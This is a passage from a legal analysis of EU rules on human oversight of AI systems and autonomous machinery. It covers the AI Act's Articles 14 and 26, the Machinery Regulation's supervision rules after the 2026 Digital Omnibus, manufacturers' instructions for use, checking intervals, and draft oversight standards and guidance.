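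The rule is hardest to apply to a humanoid robot in a private home. The Regulation also protects consumers, so the supervisor might be an owner with a phone. If a supervisory function is relevant there, the robot must stop whenever that function is inactive. It is unclear whether the function counts as active while the owner is at the cinema with the phone in a pocket, just as it is unclear when a supervisor takes a lunch break.

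### The July 2026 change

These rules cover every autonomous mobile machine, whether or not it uses AI. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council changed the additional rules for AI that is high-risk because of its role in a machine.

Annex I of the AI Act lists European product laws in two sections. Manufacturers of Section A products, such as medical devices, must comply with both the product law and the AI Act's high-risk rules. For Section B products, such as aircraft, most of the AI Act does not apply directly, and the sector's own law must adopt matching requirements. The Omnibus removed machinery from Section A and added the Machinery Regulation to Section B. Under the amended Article 2(2), high-risk AI in Section B products is subject only to the AI Act's classification rule, provisions on real-world testing, and a group of final articles, with rules on regulatory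 test environments to follow later. Articles 14 and 26 therefore do not apply directly to these products.

Article 4, the duty to support staff's AI literacy, is also missing from the list, so the change has a strange side effect. Because Article 2(2) covers only high-risk systems, on a literal reading an employer has this duty for a program that optimises battery charging but not for the high-risk system that prevents the truck from hitting people.

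The Omnibus partly fills the gap by adding a duty to Article 8 of the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must adopt delegated acts (rules made under powers given to it by the legislature) that add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III. These acts must reflect Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which includes Article 14, and the provider's duties under Articles 17 (quality management), 19 (keeping automatic logs), 72 (monitoring after sale) and 73 (reporting serious incidents). They must apply by 2 August 2028 and ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act's.

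Article 26, which requires deployers to assign competent overseers, is not on the list, probably because the Regulation has no obvious place for a duty on the employer who runs the machine. Annex III governs the design and construction of machines, and the Regulation places its duties and penalties on manufacturers, importers, distributors and representatives.

The Commission will also have to reconcile Article 14 with section 3.2.4. If a truck keeps stopping because it misclassifies a hanging plastic strip as a person, Article 14 would let an overseer disregard or override that output. Section 3.2.4 allows the supervisor only to stop the truck, start it, or move it to safety, and section 3.3 requires the truck to keep performing its own safety functions. With full power to override, the supervisor could drive the truck towards something it has classified as a person. A sensible rule might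 let the supervisor add to the truck's safety precautions but not override them, which would be narrower than Article 14 as written.

Another difficulty is that the Commission can add only "health and safety requirements", whereas Article 14 also protects fundamental rights. A detector that recognises people in wheelchairs less reliably is both a safety problem and a discrimination problem, and the delegated acts may cover the discrimination less fully.

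Until machinery has its own AI standards, the new Article 20(10) lets manufacturers use those written for the AI Act. A high-risk system that follows them is presumed to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. This does not yet help much with oversight, because the AI Act's oversight standard is still a draft and the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI do not exist yet.

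### Which machines the new requirements will cover

The delegated acts will cover only AI that meets the two conditions in Article 6(1) of the AI Act. The AI must be a safety component of a product or a product itself, and the product must require third-party assessment.

The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control does not qualify. But a component whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component, whatever its purpose. Automatic emergency braking is therefore clearly a safety component. A program that picks the fastest route normally is not, although it could be argued that a route planner is one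 if its failure would send trucks through a crowded loading area.

The condition on third-party assessment excludes more machines, because a product does not meet it unless it is on the Machinery Regulation's list of products that need special assessment. Driverless trucks as such are not on the list. A truck is covered if it uses self-evolving machine learning for a safety function, and then only that system needs assessment by a notified body. Part B of the list includes devices that detect people. The Machinery Regulation applies in Northern Ireland under the post-Brexit arrangements, and the *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) from the Department for the Economy there explains that such devices meet the AI Act's condition even though the manufacturer can opt out of outside assessment.

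The document also includes a memorandum in which the British government says it expects relatively few machines to reach the high-risk threshold at present. It based this estimate on conversations with businesses and other interested parties rather than a count of machines. If the estimate is right, section 3.2.4 will be the main supervision rule for most driverless trucks even after 2028, because a truck that detects people with an ordinary laser scanner will never come under the delegated acts.

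### What binds the employer instead

The Machinery Regulation leaves the protection of people who use machines to the Member States, whose laws must implement two European directives on safety at work. Directive 89/391/EEC, the framework directive of 1989, requires employers to ensure workers' safety and health in every aspect related to the work. Directive 2009/104/EC covers work equipment, which includes any machine used at work. Both directives already apply, whether or not a machine contains AI.

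They cover some of the same ground as Article 26 of the AI Act:

| What Article 26 requires of a deployer | Nearest duty under the two directives |
|---|---|
| Assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority | Train workers on new equipment and consider their capabilities when giving them tasks; nothing specific on authority over the machine |
| Use the system according to its instructions | Provide equipment suitable for the work, and give workers adequate information about it |
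| Monitor the system and tell the provider about risks | Maintain the equipment and, in certain cases, inspect it; no general duty to report to the manufacturer |
| Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months | Keep records of inspections and of more serious accidents |
| Inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work | Consult workers or their representatives when planning new technology |

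The directives require more in some respects. The employer must assess the risks of its equipment, keep the assessment, and adjust its measures when circumstances change. An employer that raises the number of trucks per supervisor from twelve to forty must therefore consider how this affects the people in the aisles. A labour inspector can ask for the assessment and challenge it. The employer must also adapt the work to the individual, in particular to relieve monotonous work and work at a predetermined rate. This duty would support a supervisor who complained about 72 alerts an hour. Another directive, 90/270/EEC, requires periodic breaks or changes of activity for work at display screens but does not set their frequency.

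None of these directives requires the employer to appoint someone to oversee an AI system or to give anyone the power to overrule it. They also protect workers, whereas the AI Act protects everyone. If a shop uses a driverless cleaning machine during opening hours, the duty to assess risks to staff does not by itself cover a customer's child. National law may cover the child, but this varies by country.

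Article 26 still applies in the same warehouse if an AI system has one of the uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III. These include allocating tasks based on workers' individual behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring or evaluating their performance. A summary by Latvia's central bank, *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, describes how the Commission's draft guidelines treat product safety and these listed uses separately. If the fleet software scores the supervisor's response times and the employer uses the scores to decide bonuses, then from 2 December 2027 the employer will have to assign a competent person to oversee the scoring. The AI Act will not require the employer to do this for the system that keeps the trucks from hitting people.

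A single system that handles both scoring and truck safety is harder to classify. The amended Article 43 sets the assessment procedure for a Section A product that also has an Annex III use, but it does not address Section B. A cautious supplier would keep the scoring software separate from the truck's safety system.

### Why the legislature moved machinery, and who objected

The European Parliament and Council justified the move by citing possible overlaps between the two laws, the specific nature of the machinery sector, and the need for simpler rules. The Commission's original proposal had not included any changes for machinery. Parliament voted in March 2026 to move every product in Section A to Section B, and the negotiators agreed in May to move machinery. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records the final vote in June as 423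 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. According to the Department for the Economy, the Commission had published a supporting analysis of its proposal but no separate impact assessment.

Industry had campaigned for the wider change. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), which represents technology companies, argued for putting AI requirements inside each sector's own rules instead of adding them on top, and denied that it wanted deregulation. ZVEI (2026), the German electrical industry's association, wrote that 48 associations supported the proposal and wanted a single testing process with the same level of protection. Hartmut Rauen of VDMA, the German machinery makers' association, complained that the AI Act was causing uncertainty and delaying the adoption of industrial AI. After the deal, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) estimated that a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer would save up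 to €600,000 in the first year.

That figure is the lobby group's own upper estimate of the cost of rules that had not yet started to apply. The complaint about double assessment is also somewhat overstated, because manufacturers would not have had to complete two separate assessments. For products that remain in Section A, the manufacturer follows the product law's assessment procedure, which includes the AI Act's requirements. Manufacturers may also combine the two laws' risk and quality management. The burden was still real, because they would have had to reconcile two sets of definitions, standards and guidance.

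The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) relied on these existing mechanisms in its objection. In *AI Omnibus deal weakens worker safety protections* (2026), it called the move unnecessary and warned that the change would fragment the EU's safety rules. It also feared that a narrower definition of "safety component" would let AI used by workers fall outside the high-risk category. industriAll Europe, which represents workers in mining, manufacturing and energy, objected that Section A applied the strictest duties automatically and Section B does not. AlgorithmWatch added in *The AI Omnibus* that harms from AI do not fit neatly into product safety categories.

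In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, published in *Social Europe*, ETUC officials Ståhl and Romani (2026) argued that the Omnibus has left AI safeguards for machinery unsettled until 2028, and that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee. They imagined a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes in time, but nobody can find out why the system failed.

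They are right about standards, but the limbo has another cause. The AI Act's rules for Section A products do not start until August 2028, so machinery would have had to wait anyway. The Machinery Regulation also requires records of safety-related decisions in self-evolving systems, so they overstate the gap when they write that it has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. Those records are for the authorities, however, and would not necessarily help the driver in their example. The regulation does lack the AI Act's rules on data governance and bias.

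The unions' objection becomes much stronger if the Commission is late. Article 14 would have applied to machinery in August 2028 without any further decision if machinery had stayed in Section A, but in Section B there will be no matching requirement until the Commission writes one. Eurogip likewise concludes that the effect will depend on the content of the delegated acts.

Ståhl and Romani wrote in August that the Commission had "launched a proposal" to add the missing requirements, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have published a draft. Once the Commission adopts an act, Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can extend that period by another two. To allow the full four months, the Commission would have to adopt the act by the beginning of April 2028. Manufacturers would then have at most four months to comply after seeing the final text.

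## Why timing and method end up in the instructions for use

Neither the AI Act nor the Machinery Regulation requires a manual to state a checking interval. If a written interval exists, it is still most likely to be in the manual, because both laws define a product's correct use largely by what its maker writes there.

### How the AI Act leads to the manual

For the hiring program, the chain begins with the definition of "intended purpose" in Article 3(12). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording. The intended purpose is the use the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use", as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If the provider describes the program as a tool for ranking applications that a recruiter then reads,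 the recruiter's reading is one of the conditions of use, and the provider assesses the program's risks assuming it will happen.

Article 13(3)(d) requires the instructions to cover the human oversight measures from Article 14, including any technical aids for interpreting the output. Article 26(1) requires the employer to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the program according to the instructions, and Article 26(5) requires it to monitor the program "on the basis of the instructions for use". As Gardhouse and colleagues point out, the content of this monitoring duty therefore depends on what the provider has written. The employer must compare the rejection rates of men and women every week if the manual specifies this, but can decide how often to monitor if the manual only recommends "regular" monitoring.

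Article 26(3) also leaves part of the timing to the employer. The employer must follow the instructions and assign competent people, but it remains free to organise its own resources when it implements the provider's oversight measures. For example, if the manual requires a second recruiter to reread one in twenty rejected applications, the employer must arrange this but can decide who does it, at what time of day, and how many minutes that person gets.

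The provider must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that departs from the intended purpose but results from predictable human behaviour, so it cannot remove a risk by writing an unrealistic manual. If the manual requires five minutes per application but the provider knows that recruiters usually spend one, it has to treat the one-minute review as a risk.

Even an employer that follows the manual must suspend the program if it has reason to think that using the program as instructed may be dangerous, and must inform the provider or distributor and the authority. The manual matters less for banks and other financial institutions, because they meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law.

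Sales material also helps define the intended purpose, so a provider can contradict itself. The provider might advertise in a brochure that one recruiter can handle 400 applications a day, while its instructions require five minutes for each, which adds up to more than 33 hours. The definition does not settle which document prevails.

### How machinery law leads to the manual

The Machinery Regulation is more direct. Annex III, as consolidated in EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), defines "intended use" as use in accordance with the information in the instructions. When it assesses the machine's risks, the manufacturer sets the limits of this use and must identify reasonably foreseeable misuse.

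Suppose the manual for the driverless trucks allows one supervisor to oversee at most five trucks. An employer that assigns twelve to one person is then outside the intended use. The manufacturer still has to consider this possibility, because an employer's wish to save on wages is easy to predict. Section 1.1.2(c) requires a design that prevents abnormal use if such use would create a risk, so the manufacturer may have to build in software that prevents a supervisor from connecting to a sixth truck.

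Section 1.7.4.2 lists what the instructions must contain where applicable. The list includes:

- a description of the workstations that operators are likely to occupy;
- instructions for using the machine and, if necessary, for training operators;
- the residual risks, meaning those that remain despite safe design and protective measures;
- the protective measures that the user must take;
- what to do after an accident, a breakdown or a blockage.

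For autonomous mobile machinery, section 3.6.3.3 also requires the instructions to give the characteristics of the machine's intended travel areas, work areas and danger zones. It does not mention the supervisor, even though section 3.2.4 regulates the supervisor's orders in some detail.

Section 1.7.5 of the Machinery Regulation also prohibits sales literature from contradicting the instructions on health and safety. If a manual limits each supervisor to five trucks for safety reasons, the manufacturer cannot advertise twelve. But the Regulation does not oblige the employer to follow the manual, so any such duty has to come from national law on safety at work.

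### What the manual must put a number on

Neither law expressly requires the manual to state how often a person must check the system or how quickly they must respond, though both require frequencies or measurements for other things.

| Subject | Must the manual give a figure or a frequency? |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of a high-risk AI system (AI Act, Article 13(3)(b)) | Yes, the level of accuracy and the metrics |
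| Maintenance of a high-risk AI system (Article 13(3)(e)) | Yes, how often |
| Human oversight measures (Article 13(3)(d)) | Not expressly |
| Inspections and maintenance that a machine needs for safety (Annex III, section 1.3.2) | Yes, how often |
| Noise at a machine's workstations (section 1.7.4.2) | Yes, in decibels if it exceeds a threshold |
| Wearing parts of a crop sprayer, such as nozzles (section 2.4.10) | Yes, how often to check them |
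| Operator training and the user's protective measures (section 1.7.4.2) | Not expressly |

The manual for a crop sprayer must therefore specify how often the farmer should check the nozzles, but the manual for a driverless truck need not specify how often the supervisor should check the truck. In the AI Act, the legislators asked for a frequency in the point on maintenance but not in the point on oversight directly before it. They also used the word "frequency" in Article 17, for the provider's own tests, and in Article 27, which requires certain deployers to describe how often they intend to use a system.

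A lawyer could still argue that the duty is implied. Article 13(2) requires the instructions to be "complete", and "a second recruiter rereads rejected applications" is hardly complete if it omits how many applications to reread. Similarly, if a truck is safe only when somebody looks at it every ten minutes, looking at it is a protective measure that the user must take, so it belongs in the manual. These arguments are strongest when the maker's risk assessment relies on a particular interval. If the assessment never considered one, it is much harder to show that the manual has left something out.

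### Information to users comes last

The manual is an odd place for an important safety measure, because section 1.1.2(b) ranks information to users last. A manufacturer must first eliminate hazards or minimise risks through safe design. It must then protect against the risks it cannot eliminate, for example by fitting guards or sensors. It may rely on informing users only after taking these steps, and must tell them about the remaining risks and any need for training or protective equipment. Article 9(5) of the AI Act lists design, control measures and information in the same sequence, though it does not expressly call this an order of priority.

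A guard works even when the operator is tired, and it doesn't depend on anyone reading, remembering and following a manual. The truck's manufacturer therefore cannot replace the sensor that detects people with an instruction to "watch the aisle at all times". Section 1.6.4 also requires a design that limits the need for operators to intervene. If a truck needs a human check every 30 seconds, the manufacturer should improve the truck before it considers putting that interval in the manual.

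This ranking makes the missing interval easier to defend for the truck, which has to handle urgent dangers by itself, than for the hiring program. No sensor reliably detects an unfair rejection, so much of the protection depends on a recruiter's attention. The provider can design the program to hold the letters automatically for a day, but somebody still has to read the applications in that time, and how carefully they read may depend on a sentence in the manual.

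### Why the legislature left the detail open

One reason is that each law covers very different products, from exam grading to emergency dispatch in the AI Act and from chainsaws to driverless trucks in the Machinery Regulation. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) even criticise the legislature for being too specific when it names automation bias, the only cognitive bias mentioned in Article 14. They argue that other biases may matter more in some settings, such as algorithm aversion, where people trust a program less than a human even though the program is more accurate. A fixed checking interval would fit some sectors even less well than the reference to automation bias does.

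The right timing also depends on the context, even for similar software. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an In Principle article by Krzysztof Wojdyło of the law firm Wardyński & Partners, describes a hypothetical system that watches several thousand students during an exam and removes those it flags as cheating. Removed students lose the chance to sit that exam, so he concludes that a person must examine each case before the removal and have enough time to decide. Where people can still undo the system's decisions, he would accept a later review of only the contested cases, ideally with periodic checks of others.

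Even a rule for exams alone would be hard to express as a number. If 3,000 students sit a three-hour exam and the system flags 2% of them, one overseer receives 60 cases and has three minutes for each. If it flags 10%, the overseer has 36 seconds. A statutory minimum of three minutes would require one overseer at the 2% rate and five at the 10% rate, assuming the cases arrive evenly.

European product law also assumes that the maker knows the product best. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) quotes a 2008 decision on product marketing that calls the manufacturer "best placed" to assess conformity because of its detailed knowledge of design and production. This is a good reason to let the provider of the hiring program determine which kinds of application the program tends to misjudge. But the provider doesn't know whether a recruiter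 will read an application at nine in the morning or after six hours at the screen. Laux and Ruschemeier's list of causes of automation bias includes tiredness, workload and the social environment, much of which only the employer can influence. The maker's knowledge justifies giving it part of the decision about timing, but probably not all of it.

Another reason is that laws can leave product-specific details to standards. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that the EU directive on toy safety has separate standards for trampolines, children's chemistry sets and board games based on smell. The directive itself does not need a chapter on each. In the same way, a standards committee could set one response time for emergency dispatch and another for exam grading without the legislature having to debate either.

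The last reason is that employers are free to organise work themselves, which the Commission appears to have chosen deliberately. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius compare its April 2021 proposal with a leaked draft from that January. The draft required providers to specify organisational measures and users to follow them. One measure was that overseers must be able to decide against using the system "without any reason to fear negative consequences". The published proposal instead emphasised the user's discretion. There is a practical case for this, since a company with two recruiters needs a different rota from one with two hundred, and a software firm in another country can hardly write either. But this discretion also allows an employer to give its recruiters too little time.

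Article 2(11) of the AI Act allows national laws and collective agreements that better protect workers' rights when employers use AI. A union could therefore negotiate a minimum reading time per application, at least where this protects the recruiters. It would be harder to use this article to justify a rule that benefits rejected applicants, because they do not work for the employer.

### Whether a weak manual can excuse the employer

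Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius identified the main weakness of this arrangement while the Act was still a proposal. They noted that users had no direct duty of human oversight and only had to follow the manual. A provider willing to take high regulatory risks could write instructions that did not demand rigorous oversight, and a user that followed them would not be liable.

The final Act partly fixed this. The proposal mentioned competence, training and authority only in its recitals, but Article 26(2) makes them binding and adds a requirement for the necessary support. Certain deployers must also describe in their fundamental rights impact assessment how they implement the oversight measures. But the legislators kept the employer's discretion and did not restore the leaked draft's explicit protection for overseers who refuse to use the system. An overseer with real "authority" and "support"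 would presumably have some of that protection anyway.

The change would do little for the recruiter who has 72 seconds for each application. Under the proposal, her employer could have appointed an untrained intern without breaching any express duty. Now the employer must appoint someone competent, but if the manual requires only "appropriate human review", the employer can still argue that it followed the manual. An authority would have to rely on the words "necessary support", or take action against the provider for supplying inadequate oversight measures.

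Lawyers also disagree about whether the employer, as deployer, must carry out the provider's measures. Wojdyło, writing in *In Principle*, agrees with Gardhouse and colleagues that the Act does not expressly require this, and calls the omission an essential defect. But he infers the duty from Articles 13(3)(d) and 26(1) together, since the instructions must contain the measures and the deployer must follow the instructions. He reads Article 26(3) as giving the deployer flexibility in how to carry out the measures, but not permission to skip them.

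Article 26(3) supports Wojdyło's reading. It refers to the deployer's freedom "for the purpose of implementing" the measures, which would be a strange phrase if implementation were optional. He also concludes from the Act's aims that the deployer must ensure oversight even if the provider neglects to include any oversight measures. That may be right, but the aims do not specify how often the deployer should check the system.

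Providers can also be tempted to demand too much. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that the duty on automation bias may encourage providers to design systems whose overseers correct too many outputs, which burdens deployers and the people affected. Requiring a careful check of every output in the manual would likewise place no burden on the provider. But if no employer could realistically comply, the provider would have to treat non-compliance as foreseeable misuse, so the instruction should not protect the provider.

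### Private companies and public choices

Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act "leaves important normative decisions to AI developers and users". The frequency of human checks is one such decision, because it determines how much harm an employer accepts in return for lower costs. Suppose the hiring program rejects 1,000 people a month and 20 of those rejections are wrong. If a recruiter rereads a random 5% and recognises every mistake, she will find one wrong rejection on average, compared with ten if she rereads 50%. At three minutes per application, the lower rate saves 22.5 hours of work a month but leaves nine more people wrongly rejected, and applicants have no say in the choice.

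The threshold for an alert raises the same problem. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a provider that expects a program to select minority candidates at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. If the employer interviews three out of ten women and four out of ten men, the ratio is 75%, which indicates unfairness by that standard. But interviewing one more woman would raise it to 100%, and the employer might consider the process fair even with the original figures. EU non-discrimination law, which the overseer has to respect, has relied more on context and the judgement of courts than on such statistics. The provider can therefore use the 80% threshold to decide when a human looks at the shortlist, but not whether the shortlist is lawful.

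Leaving the choice to standards committees does not make it fully public. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that the real rule-making under the AI Act will probably happen in standardisation. They point out that consumer groups lack the resources to take part, that most affected communities have no experience of the process, and that the European Parliament has no binding veto over the result. Companies may interpret the law themselves, but following a standard is cheaper and safer. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, most members of the committee writing the Act's standards come from industry.

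Defenders of open wording can reply that the provider's discretion has legal limits. Under the proportionality test in Article 14(3), a provider cannot choose 5% merely because it is cheap. Article 9 also requires the provider to test whether the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on oversight, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. A provider that relies on recruiters to catch errors should arguably measure how many they catch in the time available. That would make the proportionality test more demanding. But the provider still selects the metrics and thresholds, and could choose ones that are easy to meet.

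The conformity assessment is supposed to expose a poor choice before the product reaches the market, but the provider of the hiring program carries out this assessment itself, and the same is true of many machines. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius contrast this system with the one for medicines, where a public authority makes its own assessment before approval. Under the AI Act, the provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years and give it to an authority on a reasoned request. The authority can then ask why the provider considered 5% sufficient. This helps correct the next version of the manual, but it comes too late for people the program has already rejected.

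The best argument against a statutory interval is still that products vary so much. A check every ten minutes would let a driverless truck moving at two metres per second travel 1.2 kilometres unwatched, and would needlessly interrupt a teacher reviewing exam marks. Laux and Ruschemeier make a similar point about automation bias, arguing that measures prescribed in advance for every use are likely to miss important features of the context.

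This is a reason for the legislature not to choose the figure itself, but it does not explain why the manufacturer need not state one. For maintenance, the legislature requires each manufacturer to publish the interval its machine needs, rather than fixing one interval for every machine. It could likewise require the manual to give a maximum interval for oversight, a response time and the reasons for both, or a method for calculating the interval and response time from the number of trucks or applications. Employers would still need to assess local risks, because they might otherwise treat the published figure as sufficient even at a more dangerous site. But inspectors and worker representatives would at least have a number to challenge.

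Laux and Ruschemeier propose a more flexible solution: harmonised standards that refer to current research on how people work with AI. Providers, and ideally deployers, would have to keep their knowledge of biases and remedies up to date. Testing each oversight arrangement with real people would be the most reliable method, but they expect little support for such a costly rule and suggest a checklist verified by psychologists instead. They chose standards partly because they thought the Act was unlikely to be amended soon. The legislature did amend it in July 2026, but left Article 14 unchanged. For machinery, the Commission still has to write the delegated acts on high-risk AI, and it could perhaps use them to add supervision to the required contents of a driverless truck's manual.

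## How standards, guidance and sector rules fill the gap

A provider setting a checking interval in its manual has some guidance to draw on. A European committee is drafting a standard on human oversight, Spain's AI agency has published advice on Article 14, and regulators have specified times in seconds for a few areas, such as motorway driving. Rules tend to be more exact when they cover a narrower range of machines and tasks.

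### The draft standard on human oversight

The main document for the hiring program is prEN 18229-3, the European standard on human oversight ("prEN" marks a draft). According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two of the three European standardisation organisations, is writing it. The committee first dealt with oversight in Part 1 of the series, alongside logging and transparency, and later gave it a separate part.

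The draft went out for public comment in the summer of 2026. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the British edition, appeared on 30 July. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition, followed on 7 August, with comments open until 7 October. DIN sells the draft from €105.20, but the table of contents is free. It shows which topics the draft covers, but not how strict the text under each heading is.

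Several headings match gaps in Article 14. The part on risk management lists six subjects, and the right-hand column below is an inference from their wording:

| Heading in the draft | What the provider of the hiring program would probably have to settle |
|---|---|
| Identification of risk scenarios | What can go wrong, such as a ranking that pushes women down the list |
| Reaction timeframe | How long a recruiter has between a bad ranking and its effects |
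| Selection and documentation of measures | Which form of oversight fits into that time, and why |
| Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention | What protects applicants when nobody could act fast enough |
| Overload and conflict | What happens when a recruiter has too many cases or competing tasks |
| Review of oversight assignments | When to check that the arrangement still works |

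The order suggests the provider should work out the available time before choosing a measure. For rejection letters that go out six hours after the ranking, the provider would record six hours. DIN then lists three categories of measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. A review every Friday would come too late for those letters, so the provider would need an alert, continuous monitoring by a person, or a longer delay before the letters go out.

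None of the three categories is clearly a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, where nothing happens until a person approves. The clearest gate is in the part on remote biometric identification. One heading there covers technical measures to prevent unreviewed outputs, and another covers keeping reviewers independent, which Article 14(5) does not settle.

Two other headings may go further than the Act. One concerns testing for automation bias, whereas Article 14 mentions only awareness of it. The other, "Limitations on residual risk", is in the part on measures that the deployer carries out. It suggests a limit on how much risk a provider could leave to the employer's recruiters, and Article 14(3) does not expressly set one.

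The draft standard ends with requirements for the instructions for use and the technical documentation, so the reaction time could appear in either. If it appears only in the technical documentation, an authority can ask for it, but the recruiter may never see it. The standard is unlikely to specify a reaction time, because it has to suit every sector. It will probably give providers a method for determining one instead.

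### What citation in the Official Journal changes

Until the Official Journal cites the standard, a provider that follows it has useful evidence of good practice but no presumption of conformity. Citation creates that presumption, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proving non-conformity to the authorities.

If the provider follows the standard's method and concludes that 72 seconds per application is enough, an inspector who disagrees would have to show that the provider misapplied the method or that the program fails Article 14 anyway. The inspector would at least have a documented calculation to examine, whereas today there is only the word "effectively" to interpret. But if the method is lenient, the presumption protects every provider that uses it.

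A provider may ignore the standard and prove compliance in another way. If it follows the standard, the presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses, which an annex maps clause by clause. None of the ten areas in which the Commission asked for standards concerns the employer's duty under Article 26(2) to assign competent people, so a recruiter's employer cannot use prEN 18229-3 to prove that it has given her enough time. Member States and the European Parliament can also formally object to a cited standard, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

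CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents EN 18286, a quality management standard and the only AI Act standard adopted and cited so far. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, records its adoption on 12 July 2026 and its citation on 14 October. The standard covers how a company organises its own work, so it does not specify when a recruiter should check an AI system's output. According to the European Parliament's research service, the full set of AI Act standards missed two deadlines, in April and August 2025.

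In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC expected the public enquiry on EN 18286 to start within weeks, and the Official Journal cited the standard about a year later. A rough forecast based on that pace puts the oversight standard's citation around August 2027, four months before Articles 14 and 26 start to apply to hiring programs. A negative enquiry or a critical Commission review would quickly use up those months.

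### Who writes the standards

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes exceptional changes to procedure, agreed in October 2025 to save time. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts. After a positive public enquiry, the two organisations could skip the formal vote, in which case they would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard.

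The announcement does not name the six drafts. If the procedure applies to prEN 18229-3, a trade union that objected in September to a weak clause on overload might not see the clause corrected until the second edition, while the Commission cites the first. CEN and CENELEC reply that working groups still see each draft, that the enquiry remains open to all, and that no European AI standards work has had wider participation. They say the measure is temporary.

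Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates lobbying, had already complained to the European Ombudsman about the committee. The group called AI standard-setting unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies, and asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the clients of any consultants among them, and the minutes of their meetings. When the group had requested some of these documents earlier, Commission officials said they held none that showed the affiliations.

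In its reply to the inquiry, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the process in detail and check the result before citation. Seven of its officials follow the committee as observers, and about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. But the Commission called standardisation a "private, independently operating activity" and said it may not interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements.

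That division of labour works better for setting the strength of a lifting chain than for deciding how much time a recruiter gets, which is partly a political choice. A technical-sounding heading such as "Reaction timeframe" can hide this. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to make the development of these standards more transparent. The Commission has also proposed a new general regulation on standardisation, which Adach (2026) welcomed on behalf of OpenForum Europe in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*. The oversight standard will probably be finished before that regulation becomes law.

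### Advice from Spain and from ISO

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published the most detailed official advice on Article 14 so far. It wrote the guideline with companies and experts from the country's regulatory test programme (AESIA, 2025). The guideline is not binding, and the agency plans to update it to reflect the Digital Omnibus.

In the guideline, AESIA asks the deployer to choose the system's level of autonomy. A person can approve each action beforehand, which AESIA calls human-in-the-loop, or review and reverse actions afterwards, which it calls human-on-the-loop. Many engineers use "human-on-the-loop" to mean live monitoring, so a company that uses the term in its manual should define it. With either level, AESIA also wants a human to stay responsible for the critical decisions. The provider must then build the mechanisms that the chosen level needs, including a way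 to switch the system off immediately.

For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends approval of each action, even when there are many. It considers later review less suitable because some harm to fundamental rights is hard to reverse. This recommendation is clearer about method than Article 14, but it does not address the time that approval takes. AESIA acknowledges in the guideline that people often cannot approve every action when the volume is high.

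One of its two examples is a smart insulin pump. A doctor validates or adjusts each proposed dose, and the patient then fills the pump with that amount. Many pumps already on the market adjust the dose every five minutes, or 288 times a day, which is too often for a doctor to approve each change, even for one patient. The other example is a program that proposes how much aid a family should receive. The advice suits this case much better because a family can wait a day for an official to read the file.

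AESIA reads Article 14(3) to mean that the provider supplies the oversight measures and the deployer "must implement them". Wojdyło shares this view of the deployer's duty, but Gardhouse and colleagues do not.

AESIA suggests a forced-error mode to counter automation bias. The program deliberately produces some wrong outputs, such as an aid amount that does not fit a family's income, and the employer checks whether the official notices. AESIA would allow this only in a test environment, because a planted error in live use could lead to a real one. However, officials who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual.

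The guideline ends with a list of 32 documents that a provider or deployer can prepare, and 19 of the entries include manuals. The manuals cover the interface, the forced-error mode and the switch-off mechanism, among other things. None of the 32 descriptions requires a checking interval or a response time, so a company could complete the list without giving its overseer either one.

DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists ISO/IEC 42105, "Guidance for human oversight of AI systems", as an international draft open for comment until 16 February 2026. It is meant to help organisations decide how to arrange oversight, and a company that departs from it breaks no rule. It would create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act only if the European standards organisations adopted it and the Official Journal cited it. For quality management, the Commission declined that route and asked for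 a new European standard because the goals and definitions of the existing international one, ISO/IEC 42001, did not match the Act.

### Standards for robot arms and driverless trucks

Machine safety committees have worked on stopping distances and operating modes for decades, and their standards include figures. The standards cover remote supervisors in much less detail.

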